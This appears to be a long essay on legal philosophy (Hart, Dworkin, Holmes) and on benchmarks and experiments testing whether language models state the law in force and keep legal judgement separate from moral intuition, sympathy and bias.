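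On this view, a statement of the law in a hard case is partly a moral claim. The principles have to fit existing law, so the claim isn't simply the judge's personal opinion. A judge who thought all inheritance unjust could not use Palmer's case to abolish it.

Dworkin's theory also seems fairer to the losing side. In his view, the judges in Palmer's case enforced a principle that was already law, rather than making a new rule after Palmer acted and using it to take away his inheritance. But Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart* observes that people trying to obey the law may be just as unable to predict the outcome when judges apply principles as when they make new law.

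Part of Hart's reply dates from 1958, when he accepted that a constitution or statute can make a moral principle part of the law, and that courts may have a legal duty to decide as they think just. In a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994 after his death, he admitted that he had said too little about principles. He argued that officials' accepted practices can identify principles as well as rules, and the ban on profiting from wrongdoing was already a familiar legal maxim before Palmer's case. Hart still thought that when principles conflict and nothing settles their weight, judges have to choose and in doing so make some new law.

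Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, also rejected Dworkin's division between rules and principles and the conclusion he drew from it, that judges lack discretion. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any rules?*, used Palmer's case to argue that law can be a system of rules even when people disagree deeply and widely about its content.

The two theories would lead to different wording in an answer about a hard case. A follower of Hart would say, "Existing law leaves this open, and a court will have to choose." A follower of Dworkin might say, "On its best interpretation, the law favours you." Both should add that this is a judgement on which competent lawyers disagree, and neither could honestly call the law clear.

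### Reasonable care in a worked example

Negligence law often raises this problem because it requires people to take "reasonable care". In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, lists negligence among the legal terms that come from morals and warns that such terms can lead lawyers to slip from the legal meaning to the moral one. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. The court held that this was no excuse, so people who do their honest best can be negligent in law even though they may deserve little blame.

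But a separate legal meaning doesn't remove the need for evaluation. Suppose a ferry company in British Columbia has a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, which costs her $400. The company already knew that 1 in 50 of the chatbot's answers about refunds was wrong, but left it running for a month while engineers worked on a fix.

| Step in the argument | Kind of statement | What would settle it |
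|---|---|---|
| A business can be liable for careless false statements to its customers | Legal | Court decisions in force in British Columbia |
| The company owed this customer a duty of care | Legal, applied to the facts | Rulings on similar relationships |
| The deadline was wrong, and the company knew the error rate | Factual | The chat log and the company's records |
| Courts consider how likely and serious the harm was, and what prevention would have cost | Legal | The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999) |
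| Leaving the chatbot running for a month fell short of reasonable care | Evaluative | Argument, until a court or tribunal rules |
| The company should also apologise | Moral | Moral argument |

The evaluative step decides the case, and Learned Hand's formula for negligence seems to reduce it to arithmetic. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about refunds in the month and gets 20 wrong. If half of the 20 customers act on the answer and lose $400 each, the expected loss is $4,000. Having staff answer those questions would cost $3,000, so the company is negligent under Hand's formula. If only 1 answer in 100 were wrong, the expected loss would be $2,000 and the company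 would not be negligent.

The calculation depends on choices that aren't part of the formula. Someone has to decide whether the convenience of the 980 customers who got quick, correct answers counts in the company's favour, and whether a business may save $3,000 by knowingly leaving a few customers to bear the losses. The Canadian decision lists relevant factors without giving them fixed weights.

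This evaluation need not be purely moral, because the court in *Ryan* also allowed judges to consider industry practice and regulatory standards. If a regulator required companies to withdraw a faulty chatbot within a week, judges would have much less left to evaluate. Once a tribunal has found the ferry company careless, anyone can report that finding as a legal fact, even someone who thinks the tribunal was too harsh. The finding against Air Canada in *Moffatt* is already such a fact.

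### Law as a prediction

Holmes separated law from morality by treating legal claims as predictions. He advised students to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to avoid prison and damages. This man wants to know what the courts are likely to do, and Holmes said that by "law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A duty to keep a contract, in his view, is just a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

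Holmes's theory fits the experience of clients, who usually pay lawyers to tell them what will happen. It also allows for the evaluation in a case like the ferry company's. Holmes thought that a ruling, though logical in form, depends on an often unconscious judgement about which competing interests matter more, and a good forecaster would need to predict that judgement.

Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* that treating law as prediction fails to explain what judges themselves do. The judge in the ferry case wants to know whether the company took reasonable care. If a statement of law were a prediction of the court's decision, she would be predicting her own ruling, which could not help her reach it. Instead, she uses the rule as a reason for deciding one way or the other. A trial judge might sometimes predict what an appeal court will do, but the judges of the highest court have no higher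 court whose decisions they could predict.

The prediction theory also makes it hard to say that a final court got the law wrong, since whatever it did would be the law. Hart compared the court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's decision stands even when it is mistaken, but the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn started closer to Holmes but came to a similar view. In 1930 he wrote that, apart from being "pretty playthings", rules matter only as far as they help people predict what judges will do. Hart records that in a later edition Llewellyn called these "unhappy words" and said that law also serves to control and guide officials.

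Holmes may have meant his definition of law less strictly than it sounds. He told his audience that he was stressing the difference between law and morals only to help them learn and understand the law. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban, 1997) argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture on Holmes's essay, treats the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective as distinct but closely related ideas. A lawyer can therefore adopt the bad man's perspective when advising a client without defining law as prediction.

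A forecast for the ferry customer could be based on the company usually settling small claims, or on the tribunal having sided with customers in nine of its last ten similar cases. The company's habit of settling is not a legal reason to find it liable, and the tribunal's record matters legally only if the reasoning in those cases applies to hers. She could also have a sound claim and lose because she deleted the chat.

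### Saying where the law becomes unclear

Under any of these theories, an assistant can state the settled law plainly and point out where it becomes unsettled. If no court had ruled on a similar case, it could tell the ferry customer: "British Columbia law requires the company to take reasonable care that what it tells you is accurate. No court there has decided how soon a business must withdraw a chatbot it knows is unreliable. I think a month was too long, because staff could have answered these questions cheaply, and a tribunal would probably agree." The last sentence gives a judgement and then a forecast, and the customer can disagree with either without doubting the law in the first sentence.

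Some warning signs are easy to recognise, such as a legal test that uses a word like "reasonable" or "fair", conflicting decisions, or facts unlike those in any reported case. Others are easy to miss, as with the memorial truck, where the rule's wording looks simple but its application is doubtful. How reliably language models notice these signs, or judge what is reasonable, is an empirical question.

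People can also exaggerate how uncertain the law is. Hart complained that American lawyers' preoccupation with doubtful cases caused as much confusion as English formalism. A customer who has 15 days to appeal, and whose lawyer isn't ill, needs to hear that the deadline is day 15, without a discussion of how judges might interpret it.

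## Benchmarks on whether models state the law that exists and is in force

A model that tells a customer she has 15 days to appeal may be stating law that does not exist, or real law that does not apply at the time or place of her case. The strongest recent models have almost stopped inventing statutes, at least in one large test, but they still often apply the wrong version of a real one.

### Invented law

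Dahl and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, using questions about US federal court cases. They found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In one task, a model received a case's citation and year and had to state its main holding, the point of law that the court decided. They labelled these answers by comparing two outputs, a method that shows at least one is wrong when they contradict each other but misses mistakes they share. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and confirmed only 42 as accurate (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

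Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents before they answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. Dahl and colleagues found much higher rates, but the two studies used different questions, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much retrieval helps.

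Most of the models in those studies are now obsolete. In a more recent test of how often models invent American case law, Liu and colleagues gave eight models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Each model had been the free default in ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers have more to check.

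These rates cover only the most obvious errors. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page. For example, they counted "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" because that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They would not count a real case cited for something its judges never decided. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that a single error of this kind, such as overstating what a statute permits, can change a legal analysis and still sound plausible.

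The best recent models do much better with statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026) tested 33 models on 500 decided Thai cases. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none, while Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940. Some smaller models did far worse, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. Across all 33 models, most of the invented citations named entire laws that do not exist. Extra legal training helped one model only slightly. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented 11.1% of its citations, compared with 14.9% for the model it was built from.

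A model that reliably cites real statutes may still invent cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong but only 14.8% of the laws. A likely reason is that a country has a limited number of statutes, which other documents cite often, but a huge number of court decisions, which few people mention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make more errors on facts that appear only once in their training text.

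The measured hallucination rate also depends on what researchers check the citations against. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law from four models and looked up the statutes they cited in a database built from court decisions. In the first version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be hallucinated. The rate for the same answers fell to 0.1% to 1.1% with a much larger version built ten weeks later. All 54 citations flagged using the smaller database were real.

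The larger database flagged four citations. Two were to articles numbered beyond the end of their code, and one was to a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been to a repealed article. Checking whether a law exists can therefore fail to distinguish an invented law from a repealed one.

### The life of a statute

A statute exists once a legislature has enacted it and the government has published it, but it may not take effect for months. China's legislature passed the Arbitration Law in August 1994 and it took effect in September 1995, so anyone who relied on it in July 1995 would have been quoting a real statute that was not yet in force. A law can also enter into force on one date and apply from a later one, as the EU's new product liability directive does.

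de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, describes what can happen next. Legislatures amend statutes, usually by enacting only the new wording, so anyone who wants the text from a past date has to work through the amendments in order. A statute stops being law when the legislature repeals it, when it expires, or when a court declares it invalid. Some repeals are hard to spot because the new statute conflicts with the old one without mentioning it. A binding court decision can also change what a statute requires while its text stays the same.

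A repealed statute can still govern a new lawsuit. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, because people cannot follow a rule that does not exist yet. They sometimes apply a newer rule instead, for instance when it fills a gap in the old law or better protects people's rights.

Suppose a man in China died in 2019 without a will, a spouse, children, or living parents or grandparents. One of his two sisters was alive, and the other had died in 2015, leaving a son. In 2023 the son sues for the half of the estate that his mother would have received. The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place. The earlier Succession Law allowed this only for descendants of a dead child. Because the man died in 2019, the Succession Law applies, and the surviving sister inherits everything.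 A model that applies the current Code will wrongly answer that the nephew gets half, even if it states the Code accurately.

The answer changes again if both sisters died before their brother and nobody else could inherit. An interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court then lets the nephew rely on the Civil Code, unless distribution of the estate finished before 2021. A model therefore has to know the exceptions as well as the general rule that the law at the date of death applies.

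### Recalling a version and choosing one

To answer the nephew, a model has to know what both laws provide and work out which one applies. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models know the dates and versions of statutes and can handle dates in a case. Eight models answered 3,800 questions about Chinese statutes and court cases, divided into nine tasks. One question asks when the 2009 amendment to the Arbitration Law took effect (27 August 2009), and another asks which version was in force on 2 March 1998 (the original).

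The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the nine tasks. Each model's results come from the setting in which it scored highest overall, which for most models was the one that let them reason before answering.

| Model | Overall | Put events in order | Give the date a law took effect | Name the version in force | Say whether a version was in force | Say whether a legal right had expired |
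|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 98 | 86 | 61 | 93 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 98 | 81 | 59 | 91 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 97 | 85 | 58 | 91 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 98 | 78 | 48 | 93 | 62 |
| LegalOne-8B | 73 | 56 | 74 | 47 | 87 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70 | 92 | 59 | 37 | 79 | 57 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | 41 | 66 | 25 | 11 | 50 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 59 | 6 | 4 | 45 | 47 |

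The strongest models could nearly always put events in order. They could also usually identify whether a particular version of a statute was in force on a given date, although guessing would be right about half the time on these yes-or-no questions. Naming the version was much harder. On average, 85% of the errors on that task had the right statute but the wrong version label.

Some of those errors may be formatting mistakes. The instructions let a model give the title alone when the original version was in force, so a model that leaves out "2009 Amendment" appears to have chosen the original. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, missing labels accounted for about 60% of its version-label errors. Reasoning first cut that share to 30%, but the model then invented labels more often, and its accuracy on the task barely changed.

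*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the right version of the law for real disputes. It used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Civil Code in half of them and earlier laws in the other half. Each model was given the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. Its score was the number of correct provisions divided by the number that either the court or the model had selected. For example, a model scored 50% if it named both provisions the court relied on but gave the wrong version of one.

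Huang and colleagues tested nine models on random samples of these cases. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under earlier law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 82% and 1.4%. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier law governed.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. The models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute in 88% to 100% of 50 test questions. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies under stated conditions, such as a dispute over events from before the Code. These scores are compatible with the much lower ones for naming versions in LexKairos, because each question offered only two options and recognising a provision is easier than recalling it.

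The effect of a short reminder is stronger evidence that models often fail to use what they know. Huang and colleagues told the models to consider when the events happened and whether the new law was retroactive, but gave no rule for choosing which law to apply. On cases under earlier law, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest reasoning setting rose from 13.5% to 47.4%. The same reminder raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only to about 11%, and no model scored much above 50%.

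Newer models have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 41% on cases under earlier law, and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 32%. But some of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement seems to have come from choosing the earlier law more often when reasoning was on, including in some cases where the Civil Code applied. With reasoning turned off, it scored 12% on cases under earlier law and 79% on cases under the Code. At medium effort, it scored 41% and 68%.

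The test deliberately includes as many cases under earlier law as under the Code, so it probably overstates how often someone with a recent problem would receive outdated or premature law. The case files described when events happened, but the models often failed to act on that information. Assuming that current law applies is sensible when a question gives no dates. Software that restricts a search to the law in force on a given date would not be enough, because someone still has to decide which date matters.

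### Benchmarks with fixed answers

Thai court decisions show how often the law changes after a case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues took 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts or groups of courts and compared the statutes they cited with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 of them (50.7%), at least one cited section had since been amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the collection go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

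Some amendments change a law's wording without changing the answer to a legal question. For example, the Thai rule on dividing property after a divorce used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse", but the property is still divided equally. Of the 759 benchmark cases with amended sections, 331 involved only wording changes like this one.

In the other 428 cases the rule itself changed, which can make a fixed answer wrong. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim her late sister's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund, because the 1999 text did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. If a benchmark used this case without the date and kept "no" as the correct answer, it would mark a model wrong for giving the current rule. Changing the answer to "yes" would fix the question for a death today but contradict the court's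 decision in the original case. Checking the section number would not reveal the problem, because the amendment did not change it.

Benchmarks can go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues based an earlier benchmark on statutes from 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the current text. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only 10 gave a full date for every question, and only 9 fully recorded which version of a statute the answer relied on. They conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on which version of a statute it uses. This seems too strong, because their list includes LexKairos and the test by Huang and colleagues, which both do.

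Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of using the wrong version by giving 13 models the sections that the court had relied on, in either the text from the time or the current text. Three AI judges then scored the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points where the rule had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. The average fell by 0.79 points where the section had been repealed, so that the models had no current text to read.

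Those losses are modest, partly because a model can reach the court's verdict from the wrong text or miss it with the right one. In cases with amended sections, the models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time with the current text and 59.2% with the correct text. The wrong text mainly weakened their reasoning. Scores for which sections they cited hardly changed, so a benchmark that checks citations alone would miss most of the effect.

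Asking another model to check whether a source is still current can also fail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which replace one another much as statutes do. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 24 answers that cited a replaced standard. It caught 23 of the errors when it had only the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. When it also received a record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force, it caught one. An incomplete register of amendments could mislead an automated grader of legal answers in the same way, though the main experiment did not include legal texts.

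### Law that varies by country

A model can also state a real law that doesn't apply in the user's country. For *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) wrote 100 questions about acts that are legal in some countries and illegal in others, such as "Can I own a gun?" They asked five models each question in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. A good answer would recognise that the law varies and avoid assuming where the user lives.

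Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had the highest average (4.85), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (4.23), Gemini 2.5 Pro itself (4.03), Llama 4 Scout (3.74) and Qwen3 235B (3.38). Qwen did poorly in Chinese because it answered from Chinese law, as if the user were in China. That assumption is reasonable for most people who write in Chinese, but it could mislead someone in Singapore unless the answer states it.

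Small differences between these scores mean little. When Basu and colleagues had other models regrade a sample of answers from the whole study, GPT-5 graded 0.6 points higher on average than Gemini, and Qwen graded 0.5 points lower. The study also used machine translation and asked for answers under 50 words, which left little room to compare countries. All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

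The test is also a weak measure of whether a model knows the law of any particular country, because "It depends on where you live" could earn a high grade without stating a single rule. Huang and colleagues suggest studying whether models favour certain jurisdictions as they favour newer law, but their own test compared only newer and older law.

### Correct citations and mixed claims

A model could score perfectly on all these tests and still present opinions as law. Most questions require a provision, a date or a legal conclusion, so answers seldom need a moral view or a forecast, and the scoring would usually ignore any they included.

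Imagine that a customer in California loses money after following a chatbot's advice and receives this reply: "Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code prevents the company from arguing that its AI acted autonomously, so it must repay you." The section exists, is in force and applies in California, so a check of the citation would find no error. But losing a defence does not make the company liable. "It must repay you" might be a misreading of the law, a moral view or a prediction, and the citation makes it look like settled law in every case.

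The marking scheme used by Akarajaradwong and colleagues is more likely to catch this mistake because it grades the reasoning as well as the result. But a low mark would not show whether the model had misunderstood the statute or replaced the legal test with its own view of fairness. Distinguishing the two would require cases that keep the law and the legally relevant facts the same but vary something else, such as how sympathetic the customer seems.

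## Experiments on whether models keep legal and moral judgement apart

A researcher can test whether sympathy affects a model's legal answers by showing the model the same case twice, once with a likeable claimant and once with an unpleasant one. If nothing legally relevant has changed, the legal answer should stay the same. Psychologists have long used such vignettes, short invented cases with one or two details varied, to study people, and researchers now use them to study language models. The results seem to conflict. In one case, sympathy swayed federal judges but did not affect a model's answer, while in another study, models rated a student's character more highly because a classmate had broken her iPad.

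### Human studies repeated on models

In an early test, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight studies of people's moral and legal judgement with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. All four are 2023 models that their developers have long since replaced. For most of the studies, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model, telling it to reply with only a number.

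In one of the moral vignettes, a vice-president tells the chairman of his company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the harm follows. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. In the original study, 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered that the harm was intentional and the help was not.

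Intention matters in law too. For example, a prosecutor who charged OpenAI over the Medicare portal would have to prove intention. A model that infers intention from how bad the result was could present a moral verdict as a legal finding, and the wording would not show it.

In a legal vignette, the question was whether someone had broken a rule. The versions differed in whether the person violated the rule's wording, whether they defeated its purpose, and whether that purpose was good or bad. In an invented example, a village sets a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, either to protect children or to discourage people of another religion from driving through. Driving at 19 obeys the wording in both cases, but someone who weaves between children defeats the good purpose, and someone of that religion who drives through defeats the bad one.

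The original participants were law students in Ireland. Their ratings of how far someone had broken the rule rose by about two points when the action defeated a good purpose, but did not reliably change when it defeated a bad one. All four models also gave more weight to good purposes. GPT-4's average ratings followed the students' closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fuller argued that nobody can interpret a rule without considering its purpose, but the students and models went further by giving a purpose more weight when it was morally good. A follower of Hart would say that both groups confused law with morality.

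Two other studies tested the effect of luck. Two people who drive home equally drunk are equally careless, even if only one hits a pedestrian. But people who learn only one outcome tend to rate the conduct as more negligent when it ended badly. Three of the models did this much more strongly, with a difference between good and bad outcomes of at least 1.43 standard deviations on every question, compared with at most 0.83 for people. When GPT-4 saw both outcomes together, its negligence ratings no longer differed reliably, but it still assigned more blame and punishment to the unlucky person. At least in that set-up, it gave separate answers to a legal question and a moral one about the same conduct.

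Moral considerations also affected the models' judgements about causes. In one story, two people walk into a room and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. When it took two people to trigger the detector, both humans and models judged the rule-breaker to be more of a cause. When one person was enough, humans judged him to be less of a cause, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still judged him to be more of one.

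Even in 2023, the models did not exaggerate human intuitions on every question. People rated consent as slightly more valid when someone capable of careful thought hadn't bothered to think than when they had. The models rated it as less valid, which is closer to the traditional view among lawyers and philosophers that valid consent must be autonomous.

### Sympathy and precedent

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and on law students. The participant decides a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the case differ in how sympathetically the defendant is portrayed and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Someone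 who decided purely by the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The law students had shown a similar pattern, while the judges had shown the opposite, with sympathy influencing their decisions. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a human judge, but none worked. They concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist.

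The finding about the judges is less certain than the finding about the model. The 31 judges were divided among four versions, about eight for each, so a few unusual judges could change the result. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, calls sympathy's influence on the judges marginal. The finding about the model is also limited, because asking GPT-4o about one appeal many times can't show how it would treat a sympathetic tenant or an injured child.

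Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute with links to more than one. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the test case involves a passenger hurt in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend. Versions of the case differ in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties are, and whether the court has to apply a rule or a standard. A typical rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened, while a typical standard requires a judge to weigh each state's connections to the dispute and apply the law of the state with the most significant connection.

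According to the University of Chicago Law School, the AI applied the governing law with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. A perfect record is most impressive where a rule fixes the answer. Competent judges applying a standard can weigh the same connections differently, so a model that always reaches the same result might be treating the standard as a rule.

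This success contrasts with the Chinese cases in which models kept applying the Civil Code to events that happened before it took effect. Those models had to identify unprompted that more than one law might apply, whereas a choice-of-law experiment makes that question clear from the start.

Posner attributes the formalism to models learning the "official story" of the law from published opinions, in which judges give formal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced them. That fits both experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the training text also includes newspaper columns and forum arguments full of sympathy. Posner doesn't see the formalism as purely a strength, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. A model that ignores sympathy is better for finding out what the law provides, but it may not be better for forecasting decisions,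 since it will be wrong about judges who are swayed by sympathy.

### Judging what is reasonable

Models look much less like formalists when they judge what is reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three human studies, on negligence, consent and contracts, with models and collected about 10,000 answers. Each answer came from a separate session with no memory of the others, and Arbel assigned the versions at random, so a model could not compare versions and adjust its answers to look consistent. Such an adjustment could explain why GPT-4 stopped rating the unlucky person as more negligent once it had seen both outcomes.

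In the negligence study, the models departed from the textbooks in the same way as ordinary people. Textbooks put the most weight on comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, as Hand's formula does. People and models put more weight on whether the conduct was normal. That approach might excuse the invented ferry company if other companies were just as slow to withdraw an unreliable chatbot, even though the company was negligent under Hand's formula.

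The study of contracts is the most direct evidence on whether models separate law from morality, because it covered both whether a hidden fee was enforceable and whether it was fair. Models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, so they did not simply treat unfair fees as unenforceable. But their answers were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite legal professionals. Consumers often assume that a signature binds them to everything in the small print, when the law may not hold them to all of it. A model that shares this assumption can misjudge the law even if it distinguishes law from fairness.

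The models reproduced a paradox in people's judgements about consent. People think that a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other important matter, even when they accept that the second lie affected the person more.

Arbel wanted to know whether models could stand in for ordinary people, and designed the questions so that a model could not answer by reciting legal doctrine. The results therefore show how models judge conduct when nobody asks for the legal test. A model might still state the test correctly if asked, and Arbel accepts that models can recite Hand's formula. The risk of a misleading answer is greater when a user describes what happened and asks, "Was that negligent?", because the reply may rest on ordinary intuition but sound like a statement of law. Arbel also found that models were better at identifying which factors matter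 to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half the people said what was reasonable and the rest said what was ideal. Each model was asked only what was reasonable, 20 times per question, and was told to imagine a legal setting. The models' answers were generally close to the human average but varied much less than people's, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

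A model that replied "24 hours" every time might be recalling the statutes of American states that set this period, and so stating real law without naming the place. Or it might have turned a common opinion into a rule that exists nowhere. A tenant could not tell which had happened from the number alone.

Patel and colleagues also found that models' answers favoured governments and companies more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. They describe these findings as preliminary. If the findings hold up, a user who saw only one reply would have no way to notice the slant, because a question about reasonableness has no official answer to check against.

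### Victims, prestige and other details

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models respond to details that should make no difference. In one vignette, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. People tend to rate someone's character more highly when that person is a victim, which psychologists call the virtuous-victim effect. The other vignettes tested halo effects, in which prestige affects judgements about something else. They compared damages for discrimination by a prestigious or an ordinary employer, prison sentences for a doctor or a receptionist who stole from patients, and the likelihood of a death sentence after evidence from an expert at Yale or Ohio State University.

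The table gives the difference that each detail made. The figures for people come from earlier studies.

| | Extra points for a victim's character, out of 9 | Damages against the prestigious employer, as a multiple of those against the ordinary one | Extra years in prison for the doctor | Extra points for likelihood of a death sentence with the Ohio State expert, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
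| People | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | No valid answers | No valid answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.1 | −0.27 | 0.1 |

Most of the models favoured the victim more than people did, but prestige generally affected them less. Each figure is based on about 10 answers per version, so small differences mean little. The answers also varied widely. Gemini's damages, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

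Some of these details might be legally relevant. A doctor who steals from patients also abuses their trust, which can justify a longer sentence, and American juries can sometimes consider a company's wealth when they set punitive damages. Lucia's case is less ambiguous, because having a broken iPad isn't evidence about her character. But her case contains no legal question, so the bias it shows in moral judgement might not extend to legal judgement.

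Liu also reports that models, unlike people, did not rate a sexual assault victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy. Only two models gave valid scores for victims both with and without that earlier consent, and they gave the maximum of 9 each time, so this is weak evidence that the consent made no difference.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide much more data on sentencing in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out cases where the detail could properly affect the sentence, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. A strict formalist would give the same sentence in every version of a case, but the 16 models they tested did not. The changes in sentence were often systematic, especially for details about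 people's backgrounds.

Neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer. Models that predicted judges' actual sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. This may be because a model that learns how judges sentence people also learns the judges' prejudices.

### Whether the task explains the difference

In Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal, the model had to choose between two outcomes and had a precedent to guide it, whereas in Liu's vignettes it had to produce a sum of money or a number of years with little guidance. Chinese criminal law usually gives a range of sentences, and reasonableness is by definition a matter of judgement. So models may follow the law where it supplies an answer, and be swayed by the same things as people where it requires judgement.

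Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The speed limit in the invented village is unambiguous, yet in vignettes like that one the 2023 models' judgements still depended on whether the rule's purpose was good. The models had no instructions on whether wording or purpose should prevail, which may have left them some discretion, but a strict formalist would have followed the wording. GPT-5 also had to apply a standard in some versions of the choice-of-law case and apparently remained consistent. However, that standard depends on how closely a dispute is connected to each state, which is a more technical question than whether someone took enough care.

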